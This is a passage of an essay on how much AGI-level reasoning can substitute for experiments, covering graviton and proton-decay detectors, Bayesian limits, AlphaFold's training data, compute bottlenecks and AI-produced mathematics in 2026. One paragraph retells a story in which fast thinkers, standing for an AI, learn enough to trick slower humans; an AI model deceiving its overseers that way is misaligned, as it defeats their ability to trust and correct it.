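*Detecting single gravitons with quantum sensing* (Tobar, Manikandan and colleagues, 2024, first posted in 2023) describes a much smaller design, which would use gravitational waves from merging neutron stars. These waves contain at least 10^36 gravitons. The LIGO observatory in the United States already detects such waves by measuring how they stretch and squeeze its long arms. A metal bar can absorb energy from the same waves if it naturally vibrates at a matching frequency.

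In quantum mechanics, the energy of the bar's vibration can change only in steps of hf, where h is Planck's constant and f is the vibration's frequency. The experimenters would remove all the vibration they could, leaving the bar in its lowest energy level, and then monitor it continuously. If the bar's energy rose by one step just as LIGO detected a wave of the right frequency, the bar would probably have absorbed one graviton.

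The bar has to be the right size, since a heavy one would absorb many gravitons and a light one usually none. If it absorbs n steps of energy on average, the chance that it absorbs exactly one is

P = n × e^(-n),

which is highest when n is 1, at about 37 per cent. For the neutron-star merger that LIGO detected in August 2017, the best beryllium bar would vibrate at 100 hertz and weigh about 15 kilograms. That's about 10^26 times lighter than Jupiter.

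The main difficulty is heat. One step at 100 hertz is only about 4 × 10^-13 electronvolts. At the proposed temperature, a thousandth of a degree above absolute zero, the bar would normally be about 200,000 steps above its lowest energy. The experimenters would have to cool its vibration further and then measure it before heat leaked back in. With the very low friction that Tobar and colleagues specify, heat would add a false step about every 75 seconds. A wave like the one in 2017 passes through the bar's frequency in a few seconds, so the chance of a false step in that time would be about 5 per cent. Cosmic rays and electronic noise would add to this.

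The combination of temperature and friction would have to be at least 100 times better than existing bars have achieved. Experimenters have observed single steps of vibration only in objects weighing micrograms, about a ten-billionth of the bar's mass. Tobar and colleagues consider this the most significant challenge. The experiment is far from ready, but it would be done in a laboratory and wouldn't require moving a planet.

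### What one absorbed graviton would prove

The bar can be small partly because its result would be weaker evidence. Rothman and Boughn had chosen sources so faint that a continuous wave couldn't supply enough energy in one place to free an electron. A wave from a neutron-star merger carries far more energy than the bar needs. If we treat the wave as continuous and apply quantum mechanics only to the bar, we get the same chance of a one-step rise. Tobar and colleagues accept that their experiment couldn't prove that gravity is quantised.

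The argument for gravitons relies on conservation of energy. If the bar gains exactly one step of energy, the wave should lose the same amount. In the continuous-wave description, energy is conserved only on average, and individual steps can violate conservation. Nobody could check this directly, because it would require detecting the loss of one graviton from a wave containing 10^36 of them.

The same problem arose with light. In 1924 Niels Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater proposed a theory without photons in which energy was conserved only on average. Walther Bothe and Hans Geiger soon refuted it by showing that X-rays and electrons scatter at the same moment, as they should if energy is conserved in every collision. Shenderov, Kanex and colleagues (2024), several of whom had also worked on the original proposal, use this history in *Stimulated absorption of single gravitons* to argue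 that indirect tests could together make a strong case.

Shenderov and colleagues suggest checking whether the energy steps follow the same Planck constant as for light, and whether this depends on what the bar is made of. They would also compare how often a wave adds a step with how often it removes one, and test whether the bar responds as it should to a graviton, which theory predicts has twice the spin of a photon. Their last test, whether gravitational waves also carry momentum in fixed amounts, would need a different instrument. They agree that the kinds of experiments that settled the matter for light would be very hard to do with gravity.

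There are other ways to investigate whether gravity is quantised. Shenderov and colleagues point to a proposal to look for traces of gravitons in the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the hot early universe. If the universe expanded extremely fast in its first moments, quantum fluctuations of gravity should have left a pattern in that radiation. Astronomers have looked for it without success. Other physicists want to find out whether gravity can entangle two small objects (link their quantum states), which would be hard to explain if gravity weren't quantised. They would have to put each object in two places at once, and no one has come close to doing that with objects heavy enough for the test.

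No practical decision seems to depend on this result either. Most physicists already expect gravitons to exist, so detecting one would change few plans. A clear failure to find them would shock physicists and might eventually lead to something useful, but nobody can say what.

### Waiting for protons to decay

Some theories unite electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces into a single force at about 10^25 electronvolts, around a thousandth of the Planck energy. Most of them predict that protons eventually decay, so searching for proton decay is a cheap way to study energies that no collider could reach. The search needs little more than a large tank of water, light sensors and a long observing time.

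For times much shorter than the proton's average lifetime τ, the expected number of detected decays is

N × ε × t / τ,

where N is the number of protons, ε is the fraction of decays that the detector recognises and t is the running time. A tonne of water contains 3.3 × 10^29 protons, and more water can stand in for a longer wait.

The leading detector is Super-Kamiokande, a tank of 50,000 tonnes of water a kilometre underground in Japan. Its sensors can detect the flashes that a decaying proton's products would make. In 2020 its physicists reported on data equivalent to watching 450,000 tonnes of water for a year. They saw no decays of the most commonly predicted kind, in which the proton turns into a positron and a pion. If protons decayed this way after 2.4 × 10^34 years on average, and the detector recognised 40 per cent of the decays, they should have seen about 2.5. They concluded with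 90 per cent confidence that the lifetime for this kind of decay is longer than 2.4 × 10^34 years.

Its successor, Hyper-Kamiokande, should start around 2028 with about 188,000 tonnes of usable water, which contain 6.3 × 10^34 protons. If the proton's lifetime is 10^35 years and the detector again detects 40 per cent of decays, it should record about one every four years, or five in twenty years.

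The cost of detecting proton decay rises in proportion to the proton's lifetime. Hyper-Kamiokande was expected to cost about $600 million when it was approved, or roughly $3,200 per usable tonne of water. If the proton's lifetime were 10^38 years, physicists would need about 750 million tonnes to see one decay a year. At the same price per tonne, this would cost $2.4 trillion, a little over 2 per cent of one year's world output. A tank a tenth the size would be enough to see one decay every ten years. This estimate is based on a kind of detector that already works, unlike the designs for a Planck-energy collider.

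It still leaves out the neutrinos that cosmic rays produce when they hit the atmosphere, which occasionally cause signals that look like a proton decay. In a tank of 750 million tonnes, these false signals would greatly outnumber the real decays. Beyond that size, ten times as much water would extend the search to lifetimes only about three times as long, unless physicists found a better way to distinguish the false signals from real decays.

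Old rock could replace much of the water needed to search for proton decay. In 2024 Sebastian Baum and colleagues proposed looking for the microscopic tracks that decaying protons might have left in minerals from deep inside the Moon. Because any tracks would have built up over the rock's lifetime, 100 grams of billion-year-old rock would provide the same exposure (mass multiplied by time) as watching 100,000 tonnes of water for a year. The Moon has no atmosphere, so far fewer neutrinos would have left misleading tracks. People would have to drill deep into the Moon and examine the sample in extraordinary detail.

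Finding the proton's lifetime isn't urgent for the survival of matter. The last ordinary stars should burn out within about 10^14 years, and Super-Kamiokande has already shown that protons last vastly longer than that, at least if they decay in the commonly predicted way. A civilisation storing matter for the very distant future would want to know the lifetime, but it would have plenty of time to find out.

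Energy could be a more practical reason to care whether protons decay. Many of the theories that predict proton decay also predict magnetic monopoles, heavy particles with a single magnetic pole. According to some calculations, a monopole passing through ordinary matter would make protons decay almost at once. This could release more than 100 times as much energy per kilogram as fusing hydrogen. A civilisation that knew this was possible might save its hydrogen instead of fusing it. Observing a proton decay would make these theories more credible, but the civilisation would still have to find or make a monopole, and nobody has confirmed seeing one.

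## How far reasoning can replace experiment

Physicists reduced the mass of a proposed graviton detector from that of Jupiter to about 15 kilograms by thinking of a better design. But someone still has to build and run the detector to detect a graviton. AGI would supply a great deal of reasoning, so its effect on science depends partly on how many experiments reasoning can shrink or replace.

### Kelly and Yudkowsky

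Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008) that intelligence alone can't solve most scientific problems. He was answering people who expected a superhuman AI to cure ageing within a few years of arriving, and he called their mistake "thinkism". In his view, nobody could work out how cells age by reading all the existing papers, however clever they were, because the papers don't contain enough of the right data. Collecting that data takes experiments, and those on living things take days, months or years. He also thought that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He accepted that AI would speed up science, but expected physical processes to limit how fast it could go.

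Four months earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, had published a story with nearly the opposite moral. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, Einstein used evidence more efficiently than other physicists, but still far less efficiently than is possible.

In the story, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit a second. People in a world full of Einsteins receive about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which form a picture, and then nothing for ten years. From this picture and a few later ones, they work out much of the physics of the senders' universe. They come to understand the senders well enough to trick them. The senders think so slowly that the whole episode lasts three days for them. The people in the story stand for a fast AI, and the senders stand for real humans.

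Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligent AI watching webcam video of a falling apple would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a computational physicist's reply, takes this to mean an AI with no information except the three frames, and calls the claim wrong or at least misleading.

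Yudkowsky claimed that an AI watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. It might, because thinking of a theory doesn't require evidence for it, but the video would give the AI no reason to prefer general relativity to Newton's theory. For an apple falling one metre, the two theories' predictions differ by less than a nanometre, too little for any webcam to detect. If we track only the apple's position, testing even Galileo's law of falling bodies would take a fourth frame, because any three evenly timed points fit a curve with constant acceleration.

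### What no amount of thinking can settle

Probability theory settles part of this dispute. Suppose we have two hypotheses, H1 and H2, and some data D. Bayes's theorem gives

P(H1 | D) / P(H2 | D) = (P(D | H1) / P(D | H2)) × (P(H1) / P(H2)).

The left side is how much more likely H1 is than H2 once we know the data. The first fraction on the right compares how strongly the two hypotheses predicted the data, and the second is how much more likely H1 seemed beforehand. If both hypotheses make the same predictions about all existing data, the first fraction is 1 and the data don't change the odds, even for a superintelligence.

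Reasoning can still change the odds we give hypotheses before an experiment, for instance by showing that one of them contradicts itself. It can also show that a new theory explains old data better than its rival does. In 1915 Einstein found, without any new observations, that general relativity accounted for a small drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than fifty years.

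Kelly therefore went too far in dismissing what people could learn by reading. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers described changes in the blood of people with Raynaud's disease, which restricts blood flow to the fingers. Another group, which rarely cited the first, reported that fish oil had the opposite effects on blood. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment without doing any experiments, but it took a small trial in 1989 to show that it helped some patients.

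Yudkowsky's story makes a good case that people could learn much more from each observation, but its characters still need more observations. After years of work, the best minds on Earth are left with two theories of the first picture, and they can't choose between them until the second picture arrives ten years later. Physicists then have to make a major change to the winning theory when they see the third picture.

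### Choosing better experiments

When existing data can't separate two hypotheses, reasoning can help find an experiment that will. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 chemical compounds kills a certain bacterium, and that a test can show whether a mixture contains it. Testing the compounds one at a time would take about 512 tests on average. A chemist could test a mixture of half of them, keep whichever half contains the active compound, and split that half again. Each test halves the number of candidates, so she needs only ten, because 2^10 = 1,024. In general, this method cuts the number of tests from as many as N to about log₂ N, so a million compounds would take about 20 tests.

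The halving method uses fewer tests but could take longer, because it runs them one after another. If each test takes a week, its ten tests take ten weeks, while a laboratory with enough equipment could test all thousand compounds separately but at the same time, in one week.

But she could do better still by numbering the compounds from 0 to 1,023 in binary, so that each has ten digits. She then makes ten mixtures. The first contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. The laboratory can test all ten mixtures at once, and the results give the active compound's number in binary. This takes ten tests and one week, with no extra input except thought.

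Nobody could reliably find the compound among 1,024 with fewer than ten yes-or-no tests, because nine tests have only 512 possible sets of results. Yudkowsky acknowledged that we can't expect one bit of data to rule out more than half of the remaining hypotheses. If each test gives the wrong answer a tenth of the time, it provides only about 0.53 bits of information, so the chemist would need about 19 tests.

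The reduction in tests is so large partly because the chemist's original method was very inefficient. If each of her tests had already ruled out a quarter of the remaining candidates, she would have needed about 24, and choosing tests perfectly would have reduced that number only by a factor of 2.4. The method also relies on tests that divide the possibilities evenly. Each attempt at a combination lock rules out only one combination, so even a superintelligence with no other information would have to try about half of them on average. Most research probably falls somewhere between the compounds and the lock, but nobody has measured where.

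### The marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, rejects both the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggests asking how much extra intelligence helps with a given task, and how soon. Economists ask the same about labour and capital. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei calls the equivalent for thinking the "marginal returns to intelligence", and he lists five things that limit them:

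- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may be lacking. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for even a very powerful AI to predict much better than people can.
- People impose constraints, including laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
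- The laws of physics set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei expects these factors to limit AI a great deal at first, then less as it finds ways around them. For example, biologists might learn from cells in a dish what they now have to learn from live animals. He thinks the laws of physics are the only limit that AI could never get around.

He guesses that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a new tool, and together these arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks AI could make them at least ten times as often. A few researchers make most major discoveries, often with modest funding, which suggests to him that talent is scarcer than equipment. He also thinks many of these discoveries could have come earlier. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR,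 part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

Repeated success by the same researchers and the delay in understanding CRISPR are weaker evidence for the power of reasoning than they seem. Researchers who make one major discovery may find it easier to make another partly because the first brings them money, students and equipment. The CRISPR delay was partly a wait for data. In 1987 biologists had seen only some odd repeats in a bacterium's DNA. In 2005 they recognised the sequences between such repeats as pieces of viruses, after other laboratories had sequenced enough viruses for comparison. AGI might have guessed in 1987 what the repeats were for, but it would have had little data to check the guess against.

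Amodei doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in biology in a single year, because each experiment takes time and some have to be done in sequence. Twelve successive rounds of three-month mouse experiments take at least three years, however many mice the laboratory has. But AI could learn more from each round and design the next one better. If four rounds were enough, the experiments would take one year.

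AI could also make some experiments smaller by giving researchers better things to test. Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work. By a standard rule of thumb, each group in a trial needs about 16/d² patients, where d is the drug's effect divided by the standard deviation between patients. A drug with a d of 0.1 needs about 1,600 patients in each group, while one with a d of 1 needs about 16. Stronger drugs would therefore make trials much cheaper, though they wouldn't shorten the wait for a benefit that takes decades to appear.

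*Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a response on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress, because it sees human imperfections and existing institutions as tighter limits than Amodei does. These limits matter a lot for the first decades after AGI, but less for a civilisation that has centuries in which it could change its institutions.

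### Limits on a superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), lists limits on superintelligence, defined as AI that can outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years. The list overlaps with Amodei's and includes the laws of physics, the time that real experiments take and the limited precision of measurements. The paper adds that building things takes time and energy, and that some arrangements of matter may be impossible to make. It also includes limits on thinking. Some problems take more computing than anyone could supply, and some questions in mathematics have no method that can answer them.

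They warn that such limits don't make it easy to predict whether superintelligence could achieve a particular goal, such as curing ageing.

Genewein and colleagues also consider how quickly AI could make up for research getting harder. Research on computer chips took decades to grow 18-fold, but a company could probably run about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by diverting computing power from other work, or within weeks by installing more. The extra researchers would still have to wait for their experiments, including some purely computational ones.

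Another possible limit is what Alexander Lerchner, one of the team, calls the abstraction barrier. Today's AI systems learn mainly from concepts that people have already formed, so they may be able to recombine those concepts but not form new ones from raw observations. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a model trained only on what scientists knew before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. That seems right, but such a model would also lack measurements, such as those of the drift in Mercury's orbit, so the example doesn't show whether the missing concepts or the missing measurements matter more. An AI that couldn't form new concepts would also fall short of AGI, since people can form them.

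If AI has to form and check new concepts by interacting with the world, its progress might slow to the pace of experimental science. This is close to Kelly's view. The limit would apply even to a system with no other weaknesses.

### When simulation can replace the laboratory

Simulation replaces physical inputs with computing, and works best when scientists know the relevant laws and have enough computing power to apply them. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for its 767, which first flew in 1981, but only 11 for the 787, which first flew in 2009. By then, engineers could calculate the airflow well enough to reject most poor designs without building them.

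Sometimes scientists know the laws but can't do the calculation. Quantum mechanics covers nearly all of chemistry, but an exact description of n particles that can each be in two states takes 2^n numbers. For 300 particles, that's more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations, which they have to check against experiments. Quantum computers should help with some of these problems.

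In a chaotic system, even unlimited computing doesn't help much, because small errors in the starting measurements grow so quickly. If errors grow tenfold in a time T, a forecast remains useful for about

T × log₁₀(largest acceptable error / starting error).

Making the starting measurements a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only 3T.

When the laws of physics are in question, a simulation can't replace the experiment. If physicists simulated a large tank of water, no protons would decay under the standard theory of particles, but some would under one of the theories that unite the forces. Neither result would show what real protons do. Physicists could still use the simulations to work out how large a tank they need to distinguish between the theories, and so avoid building one that is too small.

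Kelly pointed out that people have to test simulations of living things against the real ones, which takes as long as the real processes do. But once a simulation has passed its tests, scientists can use it many times. The United States hasn't exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992. It relies instead on simulations that its scientists check against smaller experiments and data from more than 1,000 earlier explosions. These simulations would be much less reliable for a design very different from the weapons already exploded.

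### The experiments behind AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists spent decades trying to predict the shape from the chain. Kelly ridiculed the idea that an AI might solve this problem in a few hours. The humans in Yudkowsky's story solve the alien equivalent in about a century of thought, which is almost no time to the aliens. In 2020 DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold predicted most of the protein shapes in an international competition about as accurately as experiments could measure them.

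In principle, physicists could have predicted the structures of proteins by simulating how they fold, since the physical laws involved are known. But a simulation has to follow the atoms in steps of about two millionths of a billionth of a second, so simulating a single millisecond takes some 500 billion steps. AlphaFold succeeded after decades of careful physics-based modelling, and Amodei sees its success as proof that AI can solve important problems far better than people can.

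DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 protein structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists set up in 1971. Researchers had found most of these structures by growing crystals of a protein and firing X-rays at them, which can take months or years. The archive's American managers estimate that repeating this work would cost about $100,000 per structure, so replacing all the structures AlphaFold learned from would cost roughly $17 billion. DeepMind also used large databases of protein sequences that other laboratories had collected. The final training run took a few weeks on hardware equivalent to 100 to 200 graphics processors, which would probably cost less than $1 million to rent.

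Kelly was right that someone had to do the experiments first, but AlphaFold got far more out of them than anyone had before. By 2022 DeepMind and its partners had published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, over a thousand for each structure in the training data. Measuring them all at $100,000 each would have cost more than $20 trillion. The predictions don't fully replace measurements. AlphaFold gave confident predictions for only about 58 per cent of the amino acids in human proteins, and biologists still run experiments when small details matter, as they often do in drug design.

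AlphaFold might also have worked with much less data. Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues, who built an open version called OpenFold, reached nearly the same accuracy with about 10,000 protein chains. At the archive's price, those chains would have cost around $1 billion. This suggests that a better learning method could have replaced more than nine tenths of the experiments, although they already had AlphaFold's design to copy. A civilisation with AGI might have found such a design decades earlier, when the archive was small.

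Protein structures suited AI prediction unusually well because biologists had measured them in a standard way and shared the results for fifty years. Few other questions in biology have such an archive. To predict how a drug affects a whole person, AI would need very different data, and following the patients to collect it could take decades.

### Thinking and computing in AI laboratories

Experiments in AI research consist mostly of computing, so economists can try to measure how easily thinking replaces them. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu attempted this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each observation, they estimated the company's staff numbers, pay, research computing and price of computing.

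They assumed that companies do their research as cheaply as possible. When computing gets cheaper relative to staff, a company should then use more of it per employee. How much more depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r).

Here K is research computing, H is the number of staff, w is their pay and r is the price of computing. The estimate of σ was 2.58, so computing per employee rose by about 2.6 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in pay relative to the price of computing. If this is right, thinking and computing can easily replace each other, and a shortage of computing wouldn't stop a laboratory with abundant thinking from making progress.

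But an experiment on a tiny AI model may reveal little about the largest ones, so Whitfill and Wu tried a second version in which laboratories need experiments close to the size of the largest models. They counted these near-frontier experiments by dividing research computing by the computing used to train models. They estimated the elasticity between staff and near-frontier experiments at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

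The two versions give different results because they treat the same rise in spending differently. Suppose computing becomes 10 times cheaper relative to staff, and a laboratory responds by using 380 times as much per employee. It now spends 38 times as much on computing for each dollar of pay, as it might if computing were replacing people. But suppose the largest models also need 380 times as much computing. Each employee can then run the same number of near-frontier experiments as before, but each experiment costs 38 times as much relative to pay. The laboratory still runs as many per employee despite the higher price, as it would if nothing could replace them.

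The second estimate depends heavily on an assumption about research computing. Whitfill and Wu had almost no figures for it, so they set it at a third of training computing for every company in every year, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The assumption also puts training computing on both sides of the equation. The estimate can then show only whether staff numbers moved with relative prices.

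The first estimate is also insecure, because it depends on how the price of computing is calculated. Another method lowered the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89. The paper describes the results of such checks as similar, but this change would reverse the conclusion, because the scarcer input holds back output when the elasticity is below 1. Given the uncertainty, 0.89 isn't clearly different from 1. The data can't show which estimate is right, because they cover only four companies and computing grew throughout the period.

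Both versions also rely on human researchers, and AGI might change how much a small experiment reveals. If researchers could predict the behaviour of a full-sized model from experiments a thousandth of the size, the same amount of computing would allow a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu include this factor in their second version but treat it as fixed. An AI that could keep learning more from small experiments would need fewer and fewer large ones, so even an elasticity of zero might not hold research back for long.

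Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found that AI progress became self-accelerating in 49 per cent of his simulations, with no increase in computing or human researchers. But his model includes only the computing needed to run the AI researchers, not their experiments. If near-frontier experiments are hard to replace, 49 per cent is probably too high.

### AI advice for beginners

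Even a well-chosen experiment requires someone with the practical skill to carry it out, though advice from AI might provide some of that skill. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Some could consult AI models, while the rest had only ordinary internet resources. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others.

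These percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out that AI help doubled or halved the chance of finishing. The low completion rate in both groups is more informative because it suggests that written advice couldn't quickly replace hands-on training.

The trial used AI models from mid-2025, and later models may give much better advice. It also tested beginners on procedures that experts already know. Discovery depends much more on choosing which experiments to run, and the participants didn't have to make that choice.

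## What limits AI systems that do science in 2025 and 2026

The AI systems of 2025 and 2026 fall short of AGI, but in some fields they already do a good part of the thinking. If physical inputs determine how fast research advances, these systems should have helped most in fields that need few such inputs. Mathematics needs almost none, while laboratory science needs a lot of equipment, and medicine also needs patients and years of waiting.

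### Hundreds of mathematical results at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased AI model. They contain 372 groups of related results on open problems in algebra, geometry, theoretical computer science and other fields. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, and nearly every result came from one AI agent answering a single prompt. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. At that rate, one copy of the model running continuously would take about a month and a half to produce all 372 groups.

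OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. In the same article, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell what kinds of problem are still too hard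 for the model.

### What a solution costs

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports a test of five AI models on 68 unsolved problems associated with Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose problems he thought both important and difficult. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and up to 72 hours, and had to write its proofs in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. The other four models solved none.

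Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets. These raised the number of solved problems to five and the cost of all attempts to more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each and at most about $5,400 together, so more than 97 per cent of the money went on failed attempts. Most of the expense came from not knowing in advance which problems Astra could solve, which is the situation that Cotton-Barratt and Wu modelled.

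Prices that cover only the successes can be misleading. OpenAI had released ten earlier results from Astra and estimated that finding the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The estimate seems to leave out any problems that the model tried and failed to solve.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of its 68 problems by 29 October 2026, all of which were open in August. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. The progress probably came from a more capable model, and it didn't depend on any new instrument or experiment. OpenAI hasn't released that model, so nobody else can test it within Epoch's $300 budget.

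Some results cost far more. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize problems that each carry a $1 million reward. The problem is to determine whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the work took 88 hours, plus 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. The work also used many AI agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computing. So the cost of solving a problem in this small group ranges from $47 to millions of dollars, more than four orders of magnitude. This is some of the first direct evidence for the wide spread of costs that Gooen assumed, though it covers only problems that AI has solved.

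A famous problem can also take far fewer resources to solve than people feared. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI turning the whole solar system into computers to work on the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude.

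A shortage of skilled mathematicians seems to have held back at least one result. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. If he is right, the shortage delayed the result by about thirty years, and AGI would end such shortages. Witten is less hopeful about the second half of the problem, the mass gap, because he thinks there is no comparable work to build on.

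Mathematics can also lower costs in other fields. On the same day, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain type of problem. Experts are still working out what it means. If the disproof holds, some calculations may need much less computing than computer scientists had assumed.

### When checking takes longer than solving

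Alpöge published his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean. By the next day, independent mathematicians had run it through several checking programs, which found every step valid. Months earlier, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft of a rival proof, written without AI, which mathematicians are still working through. A computer can check a formal proof in about a day, while experts may need months to check an ordinary one.

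Writing the formal version can be a large job. In May 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof about distances between points in a plane. The proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it used a deep theorem that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. Some of the failures in Epoch's test may therefore be failures to formalise a proof rather than to find one. Formalising proofs should take less work as the library grows, since later proofs can reuse what is already in it.

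Lean also can't check whether a proof answers the question people meant to ask. OpenAI asked five outside physicists to check this for its Yang–Mills proof. They compared about a million lines of Lean with the original problem and said they were satisfied about two weeks after the announcement. They don't claim to fully understand the written proof, which is 1,147 pages long.

The computer-checked and published versions of a proof can even be different proofs. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't match the paper published with it. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, but no computer has checked the argument that mathematicians read in the paper.

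Understanding the results takes longest. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts in his field and found seven that seemed relevant and only one that had been checked in Lean (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). Another mathematician tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it (Information Age, *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, 2026). If an expert needed a month for each of the 372 groups, reading them all would take 31 years of work.

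More mathematicians would shorten the time people need to read proofs, as would clearer writing, which AI should be able to provide. Whether human reading would slow a civilisation with AGI depends on how much people insist on understanding the proofs. An AI could use a theorem that has been checked in Lean even if nobody can follow the proof. Using unchecked theorems would be riskier, because one mistake can invalidate everything that depends on it, as OpenAI's sign error did on a small scale.

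### Laboratories run by AI

AI may have done so well in mathematics for reasons besides the lack of physical inputs. While a model is learning, a computer can check millions of practice proofs, far more than the number of practice experiments anyone could run on mice. *Understanding AI* also raises the possibility that the kind of intelligence behind AI's proofs doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Progress in the laboratory could therefore be slower partly because AI is weaker at that work, as well as because the equipment is slow.

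In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which GPT-5 directed a robotic laboratory. They wanted a cheaper way to make proteins using the contents of broken-up cells instead of living ones. GPT-5 chose mixtures of ingredients, robots made and tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to choose the next batch. Over six rounds, the robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures. The cost of the protein fell to $422 per gram, about 40 per cent less than the $698 for the best earlier recipe.

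Once GPT-5 could search the web and read relevant papers, it took three rounds over about two months to beat the earlier recipe. Each round took roughly three weeks, although such reactions take only hours. Most of the time presumably went on preparing chemicals, moving samples through the machines and fixing problems. More robots could shorten those steps, and a more intelligent model might have needed fewer rounds.

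The companies reported the saving for only one protein, and they compared their recipe with a published one. They didn't give human scientists the same robots and number of tests, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from GPT-5's choices and how much from testing 36,000 mixtures.

Better measurement can sometimes replace equipment. In 2025 engineers at North Carolina State University described an automated laboratory that monitors chemicals continuously while they react, instead of waiting for each reaction to finish. It collected at least ten times as much data as their earlier method. People thought of this improvement, and AGI could presumably think of many more like it.

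Checking results can cause trouble in the laboratory too. In 2023 scientists at Berkeley reported that their automated A-Lab had tried 355 recipes in 17 days and made 41 of 58 target materials, which they described as new. Other chemists reviewed the measurements and concluded in 2024 that none was new. They thought that in many cases the A-Lab had made a known material and its software had misidentified it as the target. The Berkeley team disputed this, and the argument went on for months, much longer than the experiments had taken. Mathematicians can settle a dispute like this with Lean, but chemists need better measurements and people, or AI, able to interpret them.

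### Ideas in days, evidence in years

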